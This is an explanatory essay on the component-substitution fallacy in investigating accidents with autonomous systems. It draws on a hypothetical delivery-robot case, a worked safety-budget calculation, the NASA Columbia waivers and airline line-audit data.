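# The Component-Substitution Fallacy in Accident Analysis of Autonomous Systems

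## What the component-substitution fallacy is

The component-substitution fallacy is the error of explaining an accident by pointing to a weak part of the system, without working out how the system as a whole produced the accident. The weak part might be a sensor, a piece of software or a tired operator. The safety researcher David Woods named the fallacy, and software engineers have since used the term to discuss outages of online services.

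In a hypothetical example of the fallacy, a delivery robot travelling along a pavement is supposed to stop at the kerb. Its wheel sensor, which measures distance by counting wheel turns, is worn and misses some turns, so the software calculates that the robot is half a metre behind its true position. The robot rolls off the kerb into a cycle lane and a cyclist falls. The company's engineers find the worn sensor, replace it and close the investigation.

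"The sensor was bad" is true but omits most of what led to the accident. Suppose that thirty other robots in the fleet had equally worn sensors that evening and hit nobody, and that this robot had a camera that could have corrected its position, but the software gave the camera little weight after dark. When the company doubled the fleet, it had extended the interval between inspections from one month to three. The remote assistant, who handles queries from the robots but doesn't drive them, did receive a warning, but the same warning appeared fifty times a shift and had never indicated a real problem. A week earlier, the city had moved the cycle lane up to the kerb, so an overrun now ended in traffic instead of an empty gutter. Replacing the sensor changes none of these conditions, and the next robot could overrun even with a perfect sensor if its wheels slid on wet leaves.

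### Components, systems and causes

A component is any part of a system that an analyst treats as a unit. It can be hardware, software, an AI model or a person in a role, so "human error" is as much a finding about a component as "sensor failure" is. Different analysts may divide the same system differently. The robot company treats a wheel sensor as one component, while the sensor's manufacturer treats the magnet, chip and housing as separate components. A component weakness is a flaw or limit of one component that could contribute to a failure. A system is a set of components and the ways they act on one another. The analyst has to choose a system boundary, which separates the system from its surroundings. If the boundary is the robot's casing, the analysis will leave out the inspection schedule.

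Emergent properties belong to a whole system and to none of its parts, and they depend on how the parts interact. Traffic congestion is one, since no single car is congested. Safety is another. The physician Richard Cook wrote in *How Complex Systems Fail* that it does not reside in any person, device or department. The robot's safety at the kerb came from the combination of the sensor, the camera, the speed, the assistant's attention and the width of the gutter.

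An autonomous system is a machine or program with authority to act without a human approving each action. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods (2013) called the term strictly a misnomer, because no machine or person can perform well in every task and situation. They distinguished two meanings of "autonomy": self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. The definition given here covers only self-directedness. An operator can easily grant a machine more self-directedness than its abilities warrant, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust. Following a 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board, they also object to treating autonomy as a "widget", a part that can be added to a machine, when it results from the fit between machine, task and situation. On that view, the finding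 "the autonomy failed" wrongly treats autonomy as a component.

A contributing factor is a condition that helped cause an accident but was not enough to cause it alone. A root cause is the single underlying cause that some investigation methods are meant to find. Even professionals use the term "root cause" inconsistently. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) lists as a problem that the agency's own procedures and training courses contained several definitions, which staff interpreted in many ways.

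Testing whether something contributed is easier. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a proposal for investigating accidents with social robots, adopts a counterfactual test: an event contributed if the accident would not have happened without it. The cyclist would have stayed upright without the worn sensor, but the same is true of the long inspection interval and the moved cycle lane. Each passes the test, so it gives no reason to stop at the sensor.

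### Woods's statement and where it comes from

In the early 2000s, Woods helped found resilience engineering, the study of how systems cope with strain and surprise. According to Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), the field was a response to several NASA accidents, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which he helped investigate as an adviser. He described the fallacy in a talk on shock and resilience. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, quoted the passage in *Missing the forest for the trees*, an April 2023 post on his blog, Surfing Complexity.

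Woods argues that developers are always under some pressure from limited resources, limited time and the need to make a profit, so they prioritize some things over others. These decisions "guarantee there are component weaknesses", which later problems expose. Woods grants that improving those components is great and can be one of the lessons learned afterwards. But he argues that an investigator who substitutes the weaknesses for a systems-level understanding of what drove the event misses the real lessons.

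Woods also says that focusing on component weaknesses is a convenient way to ignore the system, especially because it "justifies a minimal response and avoids any struggle that systemic changes require". The robot company can order sensors immediately, but going back to monthly inspections would cost money every month, and somebody would have to argue for it against the managers who lengthened the interval. Woods offers no evidence in the passage for this claim about motives. The claim that the explanation is incomplete does not depend on it, since an investigator with nothing to gain could make the same mistake.

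The phrase seems never to have appeared in a peer-reviewed paper, though blog posts that cite Woods use it. Neither Hochstein's post nor *Resilience engineering papers*, his long reading list for the field, dates the talk. The list credits Woods with dozens of concepts but omits this one. Hochstein returned to the fallacy in August 2026, after an outage at the code-hosting service GitHub, in *GitHub, autoscaling, and the component substitution fallacy* on Surfing Complexity. He defined it there as the idea that the way to improve reliability is to concentrate on finding and fixing defective components. This definition concerns remedies, whereas Woods had described a mistake in explanation. Woods's version is more basic, since people tend to pick the remedy that fits their explanation.

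The idea is older and better documented than its name. Woods and colleagues made much the same case in *Multiple Systemic Contributors versus Root Cause*, which examines a 2013 spacewalk in which water leaked into a spacesuit and nearly drowned the astronaut. NASA had discounted signs of trouble on the previous spacewalk. They contrast the agency's root cause analysis with their own, which shows how several systemic contributors combined. They trace the underlying finding, that accidents arise from multiple factors that are each necessary but not sufficient alone, to the late 1980s. In aviation, Dekker (2011) complained in *Systems Thinking 1.0 and Systems Thinking 2.0* that a mechanistic worldview leads investigators to look for broken parts to fix.

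### The argument, step by step

Woods's passage is short and leaves some steps unspoken. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Resources are finite, so the people who build and run a system make trade-offs.
2. Trade-offs leave weak components everywhere in the system.
3. Any accident will therefore reveal some weak components.
4. So finding a weak component does not, by itself, explain why this accident happened.
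5. Some causes of accidents lie in the interactions between components and in pressures on the whole system.
6. An inquiry that stops at the component misses those causes.

Few people would dispute the opening premise that resources are finite. Woods told Increment that this is one of two unavoidable facts about the universe, the other being that things change. The step from finite resources to weak components "everywhere" is stronger than it looks, and depends on the cost of perfecting every part.

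The argument depends mostly on step 4. If the engineers would have found worn parts whatever had happened, finding them cannot establish what did happen. Hochstein argues in his GitHub post that component defects are not enough to take a system down, since a running system already has them. The same objection applies to the company's report. Thirty other robots had worn sensors and no accident, so the wear cannot explain why only the thirty-first had one.

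The words "by itself" matter because a particular weakness can pass the counterfactual test, as the robot's sensor does, and then it belongs in the explanation as a contributing factor. Step 4 only rules out inferring "we know why the accident happened" from "we found a weak part".

The first four steps of the argument are purely negative. Someone could accept them all and still doubt that interactions cause accidents, because the cause may be another broken part that nobody has found yet. Step 5 therefore needs its own evidence, ideally from accidents in which every component worked as its designers intended. Step 5 is also limited to some accidents. Cook makes the stronger claim that catastrophe always requires several failures together, because the defences stop any single one. That is plausible for the systems he names, such as healthcare and power generation, which have many layers of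 protection. It is less plausible for a cheap robot with one sensor and no backup, where a single fault may explain nearly everything that physically happened. The remaining question is then why anyone deployed the robot without a backup.

Components still matter. The robot company should replace all thirty-one worn sensors. Hochstein calls such weaknesses real issues that are worth the time to identify and follow up. But he adds that engineers' time is finite, so a team should ask what it will leave undone to make the repair, and what unexpected interactions the repair might create. Cook goes further, claiming that remedies after accidents usually make a system more complex and more tightly coupled, which makes the next accident harder to detect and block. Woods's argument does not depend on that claim and would hold even if every repair were an improvement.

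### Similar errors

Logicians have long called bad inferences from part to whole the fallacy of composition, and those from whole to part the fallacy of division. Palomar College's teaching page *Distributive Fallacy* illustrates composition with someone who concludes that a machine must be in perfect working order because every piece was brand new and passed inspection. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the ways written arguments for a system's safety break down, and illustrates both fallacies with small drones. Someone commits the fallacy of composition by arguing that a flight will succeed because the battery is new, and the fallacy of division by arguing that all the parts work because the drone has flown successfully before.

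Each of these ends in a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Component substitution can occur even when every statement about the parts and the whole is true. The report correctly says that the sensor was worn. The mistake is to treat that fact as an explanation of how the accident happened.

These errors can still lead to one another. "The robot failed, so some part of it must have failed" is the fallacy of division applied to a breakdown. Since weak parts are everywhere, investigators who start from this assumption will always find one that seems to confirm it. Another error in the catalogue, confusing necessary with sufficient conditions, is even closer to the component-substitution fallacy. Gohar and colleagues give the example of calling a drone safe because it has a collision avoidance system, which is necessary for safety but not sufficient. The robot company's engineers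 made the same mistake after the accident when they wrote as if the worn sensor, which was necessary for the accident, had been sufficient to cause it.

The substitution myth is easy to confuse with the fallacy because Woods has written about both and their names are similar. The myth is the belief that a machine can replace a person without changing the rest of the work. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that giving a task to a machine changes the task, because the person now sets goals, monitors and corrects, which requires different expertise and does not always require fewer people. For example, a company that replaces couriers with robots ends up with remote assistants. The myth is therefore a mistake about replacing workers with machines, whereas the fallacy is treating a finding about a component as an explanation of the accident. The fallacy can lead to the myth, as when an inquiry identifies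 the remote assistant as the weak component and the company installs software to do the assistant's job, then finds that someone has to monitor the software.

The search for a root cause is the hardest to tell apart from the fallacy. In Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025), Hochstein quotes a text that compares failures to weeds that grow back unless the root is dug up, and he calls this thinking "dangerously incorrect" about complex systems. The engineer John Allspaw, in Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012), says that accidents in such systems have no root cause. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn of "root cause seduction", in which assuming a root cause exists gives an illusion of control, investigators usually settle on operator error or a technical failure, and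 the organisation fixes symptoms while the same accident keeps happening.

People often commit both errors at once, but either can occur alone. Investigators can list five weak components, deny that any of them was the root cause, and still leave out how they combined. Or they can name schedule pressure across the whole company as the root cause, which is too simple but is not a finding about a component. Dekker objects to a case between these two, arguing that much of what is called systems thinking still looks for broken parts, only further from the accident in space and time. If the robot inquiry moves on from the sensor to a maintenance department that "failed to inspect", it has identified another weak component, one level higher in the organization.

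## Why limited resources guarantee weak components

The case against component substitution begins with two premises. People who build and run systems have limited resources and so make trade-offs, and those trade-offs leave weak components behind. Woods connected the two in the talk that Surfing Complexity quoted by saying, "We can't afford to perfect all components." The argument depends on this claim, because limited resources could still be enough to perfect every component. Weak components are certain only if perfecting them all would take more resources than anyone has.

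Woods's theory of graceful extensibility rests on the two facts he named to Increment, finite resources and constant change. In Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), Hochstein admits that both sound banal, but he thinks engineers forget them whenever they promise to build a system properly next time. They will again be short of time and staff, and the system will change in ways they did not foresee. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) concludes that every system performs well only in a limited range of conditions. He calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events push it outside that range.

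Designers knowingly leave some parts weak because resources are limited. Other parts become weak after the design is finished because conditions change. The delivery robot's worn wheel sensor was a nuisance when the robot overran into an empty gutter, but it became a danger to cyclists when the city moved the cycle lane. In *A Resilience Engineering look at Tradeoffs*, Woods argues that people can change trade-offs and outmanoeuvre them, but can never eliminate them.

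### Trade-offs in everyday work

People at work economise, as designers do. Throughout the day, they choose how to divide time and effort between preparing a task and doing it, a choice that the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel called the "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off". They lean towards thoroughness when safety or quality matters most and towards efficiency when output does. They cannot maximise both, and a task will fail without a minimum of each.

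A technician with forty robots to inspect before morning will skip the tests that have never found anything. On most nights nothing goes wrong and the robots go out on time, so the technician keeps skipping them. Hollnagel, in *The ETTO Principle*, rejects the assumption that failures and successes have different origins. The shortcut that came before the accident also came before hundreds of uneventful days. Software teams face the same pressure. Hochstein, in *Why this stuff is hard*, describes a double bind in which engineers must deliver new features without breaking anything, and have little time to reflect on their work.

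In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) describes where such adjustments lead over months and years. He pictures the possible ways of doing a job as positions in a space with three boundaries. The company fails economically past the first, staff have more work than they will accept past the second, and the work is no longer safe past the third. Managers push the work away from economic failure by asking for lower costs, and staff move it away from overload by finding easier methods. Both tend to move it towards the safety boundary. People also vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, so work that has drifted close to the boundary may cross it on an ordinary day. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while somebody keeps them up.

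Layers of defence make the drift harder to notice. If the technician skips the wheel-sensor test, the camera may still stop the robot at the kerb, and nobody notices that one of its two protections is gone. Rasmussen infers that layered defences will decay systematically wherever cost pressure dominates. One person's safety margin also depends on how much margin people in other departments have already given up. His example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people at different times handled the ship's design, its cargo, the passenger numbers, the berths and the timetable. Each was trying to be cost-effective in their own work, and Rasmussen argues that none of them could see the complete picture.

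Rasmussen's evidence for his model is limited. He cites court reports on the disasters at Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, but doesn't compare them with organisations that felt the same pressure and didn't drift. He blames an "aggressive, competitive environment", which doesn't fit Chernobyl well because it was a Soviet state plant. His diagram also has no units, so nobody can use it to predict how fast an organisation will drift. The argument about weak components, though, depends only on the direction of the drift. People do tend to drop steps that seem to make no difference, and few organisations reward them for adding steps.

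### Dividing a safety budget

A small calculation shows that a company would still have weak components even if it avoided drift and shortcuts and divided its safety budget as well as possible.

Let Lᵢ be the company's estimate of the loss if component i fails. Let a be the probability that a component will fail within a year if the company spends nothing on it, and let rᵢ be the money the company spends on component i. Each unit of money cuts the remaining probability by the same proportion, so that spending rᵢ brings it down to a·exp(−rᵢ). One unit leaves 37% of the original risk, two units leave 14%, and no finite sum leaves none. With a total budget R, the company wants to minimise

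Σ Lᵢ · a · exp(−rᵢ), subject to Σ rᵢ = R and every rᵢ ≥ 0.

The usual method is to introduce a multiplier, λ, which measures how much expected loss one more unit of budget would save. Setting the derivative to zero for each component that receives money gives

Lᵢ · a · exp(−rᵢ) = λ.

The left-hand side is the expected loss that remains on component i. It is also the rate at which further spending on that component reduces the loss, because the exponential function is its own derivative. Every funded component must therefore end with the same expected loss. If two of them differed, the company could move a little money from the one with the smaller expected loss to the one with the larger and come out ahead. A component whose expected loss starts below λ receives nothing, since even the first euro would save more elsewhere. Both cases fit into one formula:

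rᵢ = max(0, ln(Lᵢ · a / λ)).

Suppose the delivery robot has four components and a is 0.1 for each. All amounts are in thousands of euros. A battery fire would cost 100. A failure of the camera, which the robot uses to avoid pedestrians, would cost 40. A failure of the wheel sensor would cost 10, because the robot would be wrecked in the gutter. A failure of the lamp, which lights the pavement for the camera at night, would cost 1. The company has 3 to spend on each robot.

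If only the battery and the camera receive money, the spending on them must add up to the budget, so ln(10/λ) + ln(4/λ) = 3, which gives λ ≈ 1.41. The wheel sensor starts with an expected loss of 1 and the lamp with 0.1, both below 1.41, so the company is right to spend nothing on them.

| Component | Estimated loss | Expected loss with no spending | Spending if R = 3 | Failure probability | Spending if R = 6 | Failure probability |
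|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 100 | 10 | 1.96 | 1.4% | 3.07 | 0.5% |
| Camera | 40 | 4 | 1.04 | 3.5% | 2.16 | 1.2% |
| Wheel sensor | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.77 | 4.6% |
| Lamp | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |

With a budget of 3, about four in five component failures will occur in the wheel sensor and the lamp, on which the company spent nothing. Investigators will therefore usually examine a failed part that the company chose to neglect, which was the right choice given its own figures.

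Doubling the budget helps the wheel sensor but not the lamp, which gets no money until the budget passes about 10.6. The returns also shrink quickly. The first 3 reduce the total expected loss from 15.1 to 3.9, and the next 3 reduce it only to 1.5. If a company set its own budget and kept spending only while an extra euro saved at least a euro of expected loss, it would stop at about 3.7, before spending anything on the wheel sensor or the lamp. Diminishing returns are therefore enough to leave some components weak, even if nobody imposes a tight budget.

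The premise that trade-offs leave weak components "everywhere" is too strong. The battery in the example is in good condition. How many weak parts a system has depends on the analyst's standard and the total number of parts. Bringing each of the robot's four components down to a 1% chance of failure would cost about 9.2, which some companies could afford. Meeting the same standard in a machine with a thousand such components would cost about 2,300. The premise is most reliable for large systems, which have too many parts for the budget to bring them all up to standard.

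### When an estimate is wrong

The company's plan depends on the accuracy of its estimates. Suppose that a failure of the wheel sensor would cause a loss of 200, because the city has moved the cycle lane and an overrun now injures a cyclist. The expected loss under the plan is then 22.9, although the company believes it is 3.9, and the whole difference comes from a part that received no money. After the accident, investigators correctly report that the sensor was worn and had no budget, but they would have found the same thing if the city had not moved the lane.

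With the correct figure, the company would have spent 1.77 on the wheel sensor, 1.07 on the battery and 0.16 on the camera. The sensor's failure probability would have dropped to 1.7%, but the camera's would have been 8.5% instead of 3.5%. The expected loss would have fallen substantially, to 10.3. After an accident, investigators would still have found a weak component, though a different one.

Something similar happened at Canva, an online design service. According to the company's account of an outage, which appears in Surfing Complexity's *The Canva outage*, engineers had already identified a performance bug that reduced how much traffic the service's entry point could handle. They had underestimated the bug's impact and so had not hurried the fix, which entered the release process on the day of the outage.

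An accident can also distort the next round of spending. If the robot company reacted by putting its whole budget into wheel sensors, the expected loss would be 15.1, better than under the old plan but far worse than the 10.3 it could reach by dividing the money again. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA promised to carry out all of the official inquiry's recommendations for a return to flight. A status report on the space news site SpaceRef called this perhaps necessary in the circumstances but possibly a mistake. NASA already had a list of hardware risks to the shuttle and a programme of upgrades, and ideally it would have ranked the new recommendations against them.

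### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the loss from each component's failure is the same whatever else has failed, and that money spent on one component has no effect on another. Failures that tend to coincide would not change the total, because expected losses add up even when failures are correlated. The total becomes inaccurate when two failures together cause a larger loss than the sum of what each would cause alone.

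In the original estimates, a worn wheel sensor alone costs little because the camera still detects the kerb, and a dead lamp alone costs little because the wheel sensor still detects it. If both fail on the same night, the robot rolls into traffic, at an extra cost of, say, 500. If the failures are independent, this happens in 1% of years and adds 5 to the expected loss, more than everything else on the company's list combined. If the same damp gets into both parts so that they always fail together, it adds 50. The company has spent nothing on either part, and it could not have found this risk by estimating the loss from each component separately.

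NASA's shuttle programme had this gap. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), by 2001 the programme no longer required its contractor Boeing to analyse hazards across the whole vehicle. Boeing analysed them subsystem by subsystem, and the Board judged that this approach could not identify harmful interactions between systems.

The formula also leaves out people's reactions. In it, money spent on a component always makes it safer. Rasmussen argues that people tend to adapt to a wider safety margin and use it up, as with anti-lock car brakes. A robot company that fits a better camera may raise the robots' speed, so that some of the money buys faster deliveries rather than safety. Rasmussen also objects to explaining accidents as chance coincidences of independent failures. In his view, accidents such as Bhopal and Zeebrugge happened because one pressure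 was wearing down many defences at once. If so, the calculation shows why weak components exist but understates how often they fail together.

### Designs tuned to expected hazards

*Highly Optimized Tolerance*, published in 1999 by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, models the same problem, but with layout mattering as well as spending. The model is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each either empty or holding one tree. A spark lands somewhere, and the fire burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds living trees afterwards. If trees grow at random, planting more raises the yield until the forest reaches a critical density, at which most trees join into one connected mass. Beyond that density, the yield collapses.

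A forester who knows where sparks usually fall can do much better. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, always on the square that gave the highest expected yield, and the forest passed the critical density and still reached yields above 0.9. The empty squares formed firebreaks, which were close together where sparks were common and far apart where they were rare, for the same reason the robot company spent its money on the battery and not on the wheel sensor.

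The high yield comes with new sensitivities. One tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through to the next stand. If a forester plans for sparks concentrated in one corner and they start falling evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones, because the big unbroken stands are where the forester expected no sparks. A random forest has neither sensitivity, but its fires are far larger on average. Carlson and Doyle call the designed state "highly optimized tolerance". It is robust to the disturbances its designers planned for, and hypersensitive to design flaws and unforeseen disturbances. The wheel sensor's true cost of 200 is an unforeseen disturbance.

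*Some results on a class of functional optimization problems* (2018) gives a general form of the calculation, in which losses fall as a power of the resource used instead of exponentially. The best plan then gives each place a share of protection proportional to p^(1/(γ+1)), where p is the probability of trouble there and γ measures how quickly protection reduces the loss. With γ = 1, a place where trouble is a hundred times less likely receives a tenth of the protection. Unlikely troubles therefore receive little protection in both versions, but the hard cut-off in the robot example, where the lamp receives none, comes from the exponential curve.

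Carlson and Doyle also claimed to explain why the sizes of disasters so often follow a power law, a pattern in which very large events are much more common than under a bell curve. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that their general model produces a power law only by assuming other power laws at the start. This objection does not affect their result about fragility, which is what matters for accident analysis. Carlson and Doyle themselves state a bigger limitation, which is that their forest is emphatically not a realistic model of any specific system. It proves that optimising for expected hazards can produce hidden fragility, but finding out whether this has happened in a given aircraft or data centre requires examining that system.

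Designers can reduce some of the fragility. Carlson and Doyle mention the common engineering practice of aiming below the peak yield and leaving extra gaps. A reply to them, *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, shows that a design chosen to avoid total ruin is more robust than one chosen for the best average, even if the optimisation contains no mistakes. In work on supply chains, *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) calls fragility "a design choice, not a fatality" and finds that having enough alternative suppliers can remove the fragile state entirely.

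These results show that limited resources do not guarantee any particular degree of fragility. But spare suppliers and wider firebreaks use resources, and *Resilience* (2026) concludes that a system able to cope with various shocks cannot also maximise performance. Cautious designs still have weak components. If the robot company squared each loss to give disasters more weight, it would spend 2.42 on the battery, 0.58 on the camera and still nothing on the wheel sensor.

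### Flaws in working systems

If the argument is right, inspectors should find many known flaws in complex systems that are working normally, and Cook claims that such flaws are always present. Operators regard each one as minor, he writes, because it cannot cause a failure alone. He thinks cost is the main obstacle to removing them all. It is also hard to see before an accident how a given flaw might contribute to one, and the set of flaws keeps changing with new technology, new ways of organising work and the repairs themselves. A complex system therefore runs in a broken state, kept going by its redundancies and by people who work around the defects. Woods similarly argues in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* that automated systems are more brittle than their owners realise, and that they fail less often than this brittleness would suggest because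 people compensate for it.

Cook's essay contains no data, but data are available for the space shuttle. NASA kept a Critical Item List of the shuttle's hazards, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 5,396 entries. Of these, 4,222 belonged to the most serious category, which the Board defined as component failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of those, about three in four. A waiver meant that NASA could not redesign or replace the component and had decided to fly with it. More than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

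The count of 3,233 exaggerates the number of current dangers. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that a two-year review after the accident reduced a total of nearly 6,000 waivers to about 500. Many of the discarded waivers concerned parts that no longer flew or that engineers had since redesigned. Others were duplicates, and a single type of problem could generate hundreds of waivers. The original count is still good evidence that managers could not have kept track of the risks they had accepted. The remaining 500 better support Cook because they were still in place after NASA had grounded the fleet and reviewed every known violation of its engineering and safety requirements, though not all of them concerned the most critical systems.

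The flaws remained partly because of money. In March 2000 NASA presented Congress with a programme of safety upgrades, including new landing-gear tyres, cockpit electronics and engine monitoring, to keep the shuttle flying safely until 2012 and beyond. The Board found that NASA had deferred or failed to approve almost all of them, because its leaders accepted upgrades only if they were financially feasible. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods describes the accident as the end of a period in which NASA's systems grew more brittle under pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper", and treats that slogan as an example of his two assumptions.

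After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the US Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that SUBSAFE grants very few waivers and is relatively immune to budget pressure, and that a separate organisation has to approve any departure from the requirements. At NASA, the managers responsible for cost and schedule also controlled the waivers. Thousands of waivers are therefore avoidable, but the Navy still faces a trade-off. It has chosen a class of hazards on which it will not economise, and the money and time for that come from something else. The Board held the Navy up as a model, but accepted that no organisation with high-risk technology can stay free of accidents indefinitely.

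### Necessary weakness and negligence

This argument can sound like an excuse for manufacturers. Some weaknesses cost little to remove, and leaving them in place is negligence. The Boeing 737 MAX software that relied on a single sensor is an obvious candidate. And if every design involves trade-offs, a company can call any weakness a trade-off after an accident, even one that nobody decided to accept.

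The calculation partly answers the complaint about cheap repairs, but it rests on the false assumption that money works equally well on every component. Suppose that each euro spent on the wheel sensor does five times as much as a euro spent on the battery or the camera, perhaps because a simple cover keeps out the dirt. Moving €200 from the battery and the camera to the sensor would then cut the sensor's failure probability from 10% to 3.7% and save about €630 in expected loss, while adding only about €300 in expected loss from the other two components. A company could tell from its own figures, without hindsight about the cyclist or the cycle lane, that leaving the cover off would be a mistake.

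Limited resources guarantee that some component will be weak, but they don't determine which one. A company therefore makes a logical error if it argues from limited resources alone that a particular weakness was unavoidable. The robot company could not have perfected every part, but it could certainly have fitted a cover to the wheel sensor. Critics can make the opposite error by showing that one weakness was avoidable and concluding that the company could have built a machine with none.

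The complaint that "trade-off" excuses everything is harder to answer, because the theories are open to it. If people trade thoroughness for efficiency all the time, as Hollnagel suggests, then a trade-off preceded every accident and every uneventful shift, so citing one explains neither. The term is informative only when the analyst adds what the company did with the money it saved, who decided, and what they knew at the time. When the robot company doubled its fleet and stretched the inspection interval from one month to three, its managers may have compared the saving with the likely losses and got the estimate wrong. In that case they made a trade-off in the full sense, and the question is whether their estimate was reasonable. If nobody asked what the longer interval would do to the sensors, the company made no such trade-off.

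Rasmussen's drift falls between these cases. The sensors may have worn out without any manager deciding to let them. Technicians dropped one test, schedulers allowed a few more days, and each step looked harmless to the person who took it, so it would be hard to call any of them negligent. But somebody could have seen the trend in the company's inspection records, and it is fair to ask its managers whether anyone had the job of checking them.

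## What finding a weak component can and cannot show

If weak parts are common, investigators who take apart a crashed machine will probably find one, whatever caused the crash, and the more parts they check, the more likely this is. Suppose each part of the delivery robot has a 10% chance of being out of specification on any day, independently of the others. Investigators who check five parts will find a fault on 41% of days, and those who check twenty will find one on 88%, even if the faults have nothing to do with accidents. The premise that any accident will reveal weak components is therefore nearly true for a large machine examined thoroughly, but exaggerated for a simple one.

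Finding a weak component does not, by itself, explain the accident. To test whether the weakness explains it, investigators need to know how often the same weakness was present when nothing went wrong, and they cannot learn that from accidents.

### A flaw in nine accidents out of ten

Suppose the robot company reviews 1,000 trips, of which 10 ended in an accident. The wheel sensor was worn on 9 of the 10 accident trips (90%) and on 792 of the 990 uneventful trips (80%). A manager who read only the accident files would probably blame worn sensors, without seeing how common they were on the uneventful trips.

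Of the 801 trips with a worn sensor, 9 ended in an accident (1.12%). Of the 199 trips with a good sensor, one did (0.50%). The flaw roughly doubles the risk, yet almost 99% of the trips with a worn sensor ended without an accident.

A necessary condition for accidents is one without which they never happen. Wear is not necessary in this sense, because a robot with a good sensor also had an accident. Wear may still have been necessary for one particular accident, if that robot would have stopped in time with a good sensor, but we can't tell from the counts. A sufficient condition always produces an accident, and wear does not, since 792 trips with worn sensors were uneventful. A risk factor is a condition under which accidents are more frequent, and wear appears to be one. An explanation must go further and account for the accident on a particular trip.

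The figures do support a repair. If wear itself causes the difference in accident rates, and robots given new sensors would have accidents at the 0.50% rate, replacing every worn sensor would reduce the ten accidents to about five. The company would avoid one accident for every 161 trips that robots would otherwise have made with worn sensors. The repair is worthwhile if its cost per trip is less than 1/161 of the cost of an accident.

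The company should be careful with that estimate. Robots with worn sensors may also be older or work on busier streets, and then new sensors would help less. Ten accidents is also a very small sample. Even if wear had no effect, nine or more of ten accidents would involve worn sensors about 38% of the time, because most trips do. One more accident with a good sensor would raise the rate for good sensors to 1.0% and remove nearly all of the difference between good and worn sensors.

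Even if the doubled risk is real, about four of the nine accidents would have happened anyway, and no one can tell from the totals which four. To explain a particular accident, the company has to ask why this trip failed when 792 others with the same wear did not. Philosophers call this kind of question contrastive, because it asks why one thing happened rather than another. Since all of these trips had the wear, the answer has to be something that differed between this trip and the others.

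Suppose the company sorts the same trips by the time of day:

| Trips | Number | Accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn sensor, daylight | 761 | 3 | 0.39% |
| Worn sensor, after dark | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Good sensor, daylight | 189 | 1 | 0.53% |
| Good sensor, after dark | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In daylight, a worn sensor makes no visible difference. The extra accidents all happened on the 40 trips made in the dark with a worn sensor. This fits the robot's design, since its software gives the camera little weight at night. For those six accidents, "the sensor was worn and the robot was disregarding its camera" is a much better explanation than "the sensor was worn", but it is still incomplete, because 34 trips under the same conditions ended well. It is also uncertain whether the sensor's condition matters after dark. If darkness alone carried a 15% risk of an accident, ten night trips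 with good sensors would all end without one about one time in five.

### Errors and malfunctions on ordinary flights

Airlines have collected real figures of this kind. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a scheduled flight and records what goes wrong and how the crew deals with it. Researchers at the University of Texas began developing the method with Delta Air Lines in 1994. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports results for 4,532 flights from 25 audits between 2002 and 2006.

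The observers record "threats", which are events outside the crew's influence that the crew must manage, such as a storm, a difficult instruction from air traffic control or a malfunction. They also record crew errors and the "undesired aircraft states" that errors lead to, such as flying at the wrong speed or being badly placed for landing. Airlines promise crews confidentiality, because pilots who feared punishment would fly unusually carefully while someone watched. Observers train for five days and make at least two sample observations before the trainers certify them. Analysts then check the coding of every threat and error, and the airline's own experts review the data.

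Flights had an average of 4.2 threats, and 3% had none. Crews made at least one error on about 80% of flights, and they failed to notice or respond to about 45% of the errors. About a third of flights reached an undesired aircraft state. If pilots count as components, an investigator who examined ordinary flights at random would find a component weakness in about four out of five.

The exact rate of errors and faults varies with the sample. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005) reports crew errors on 64% of 1,310 flights by US airlines, and aircraft malfunctions or known equipment defects on 23%. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, describes the same general finding from 1947, when Fitts and Jones studied military pilots after official investigations had blamed crashes on pilot error. The pilots misread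 instruments and operated the wrong controls fairly often, but they usually caught the mistake in time, and a mistake seldom led to disaster without other unfavourable circumstances.

A comparison with accidents is harder to make. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) compares LOSA data from 9,155 ordinary flights with data from 26 accidents. US regulators and the aviation industry set up the working group, which included Woods. Malfunctions were a threat on 20% of the ordinary flights and a factor in 15% of the accidents. Pilots failed to check each other's entries and actions properly in almost 60% of the accidents, more than twice the share on ordinary flights. On these figures, poor cross-checking looks like a risk factor, but malfunctions do not.

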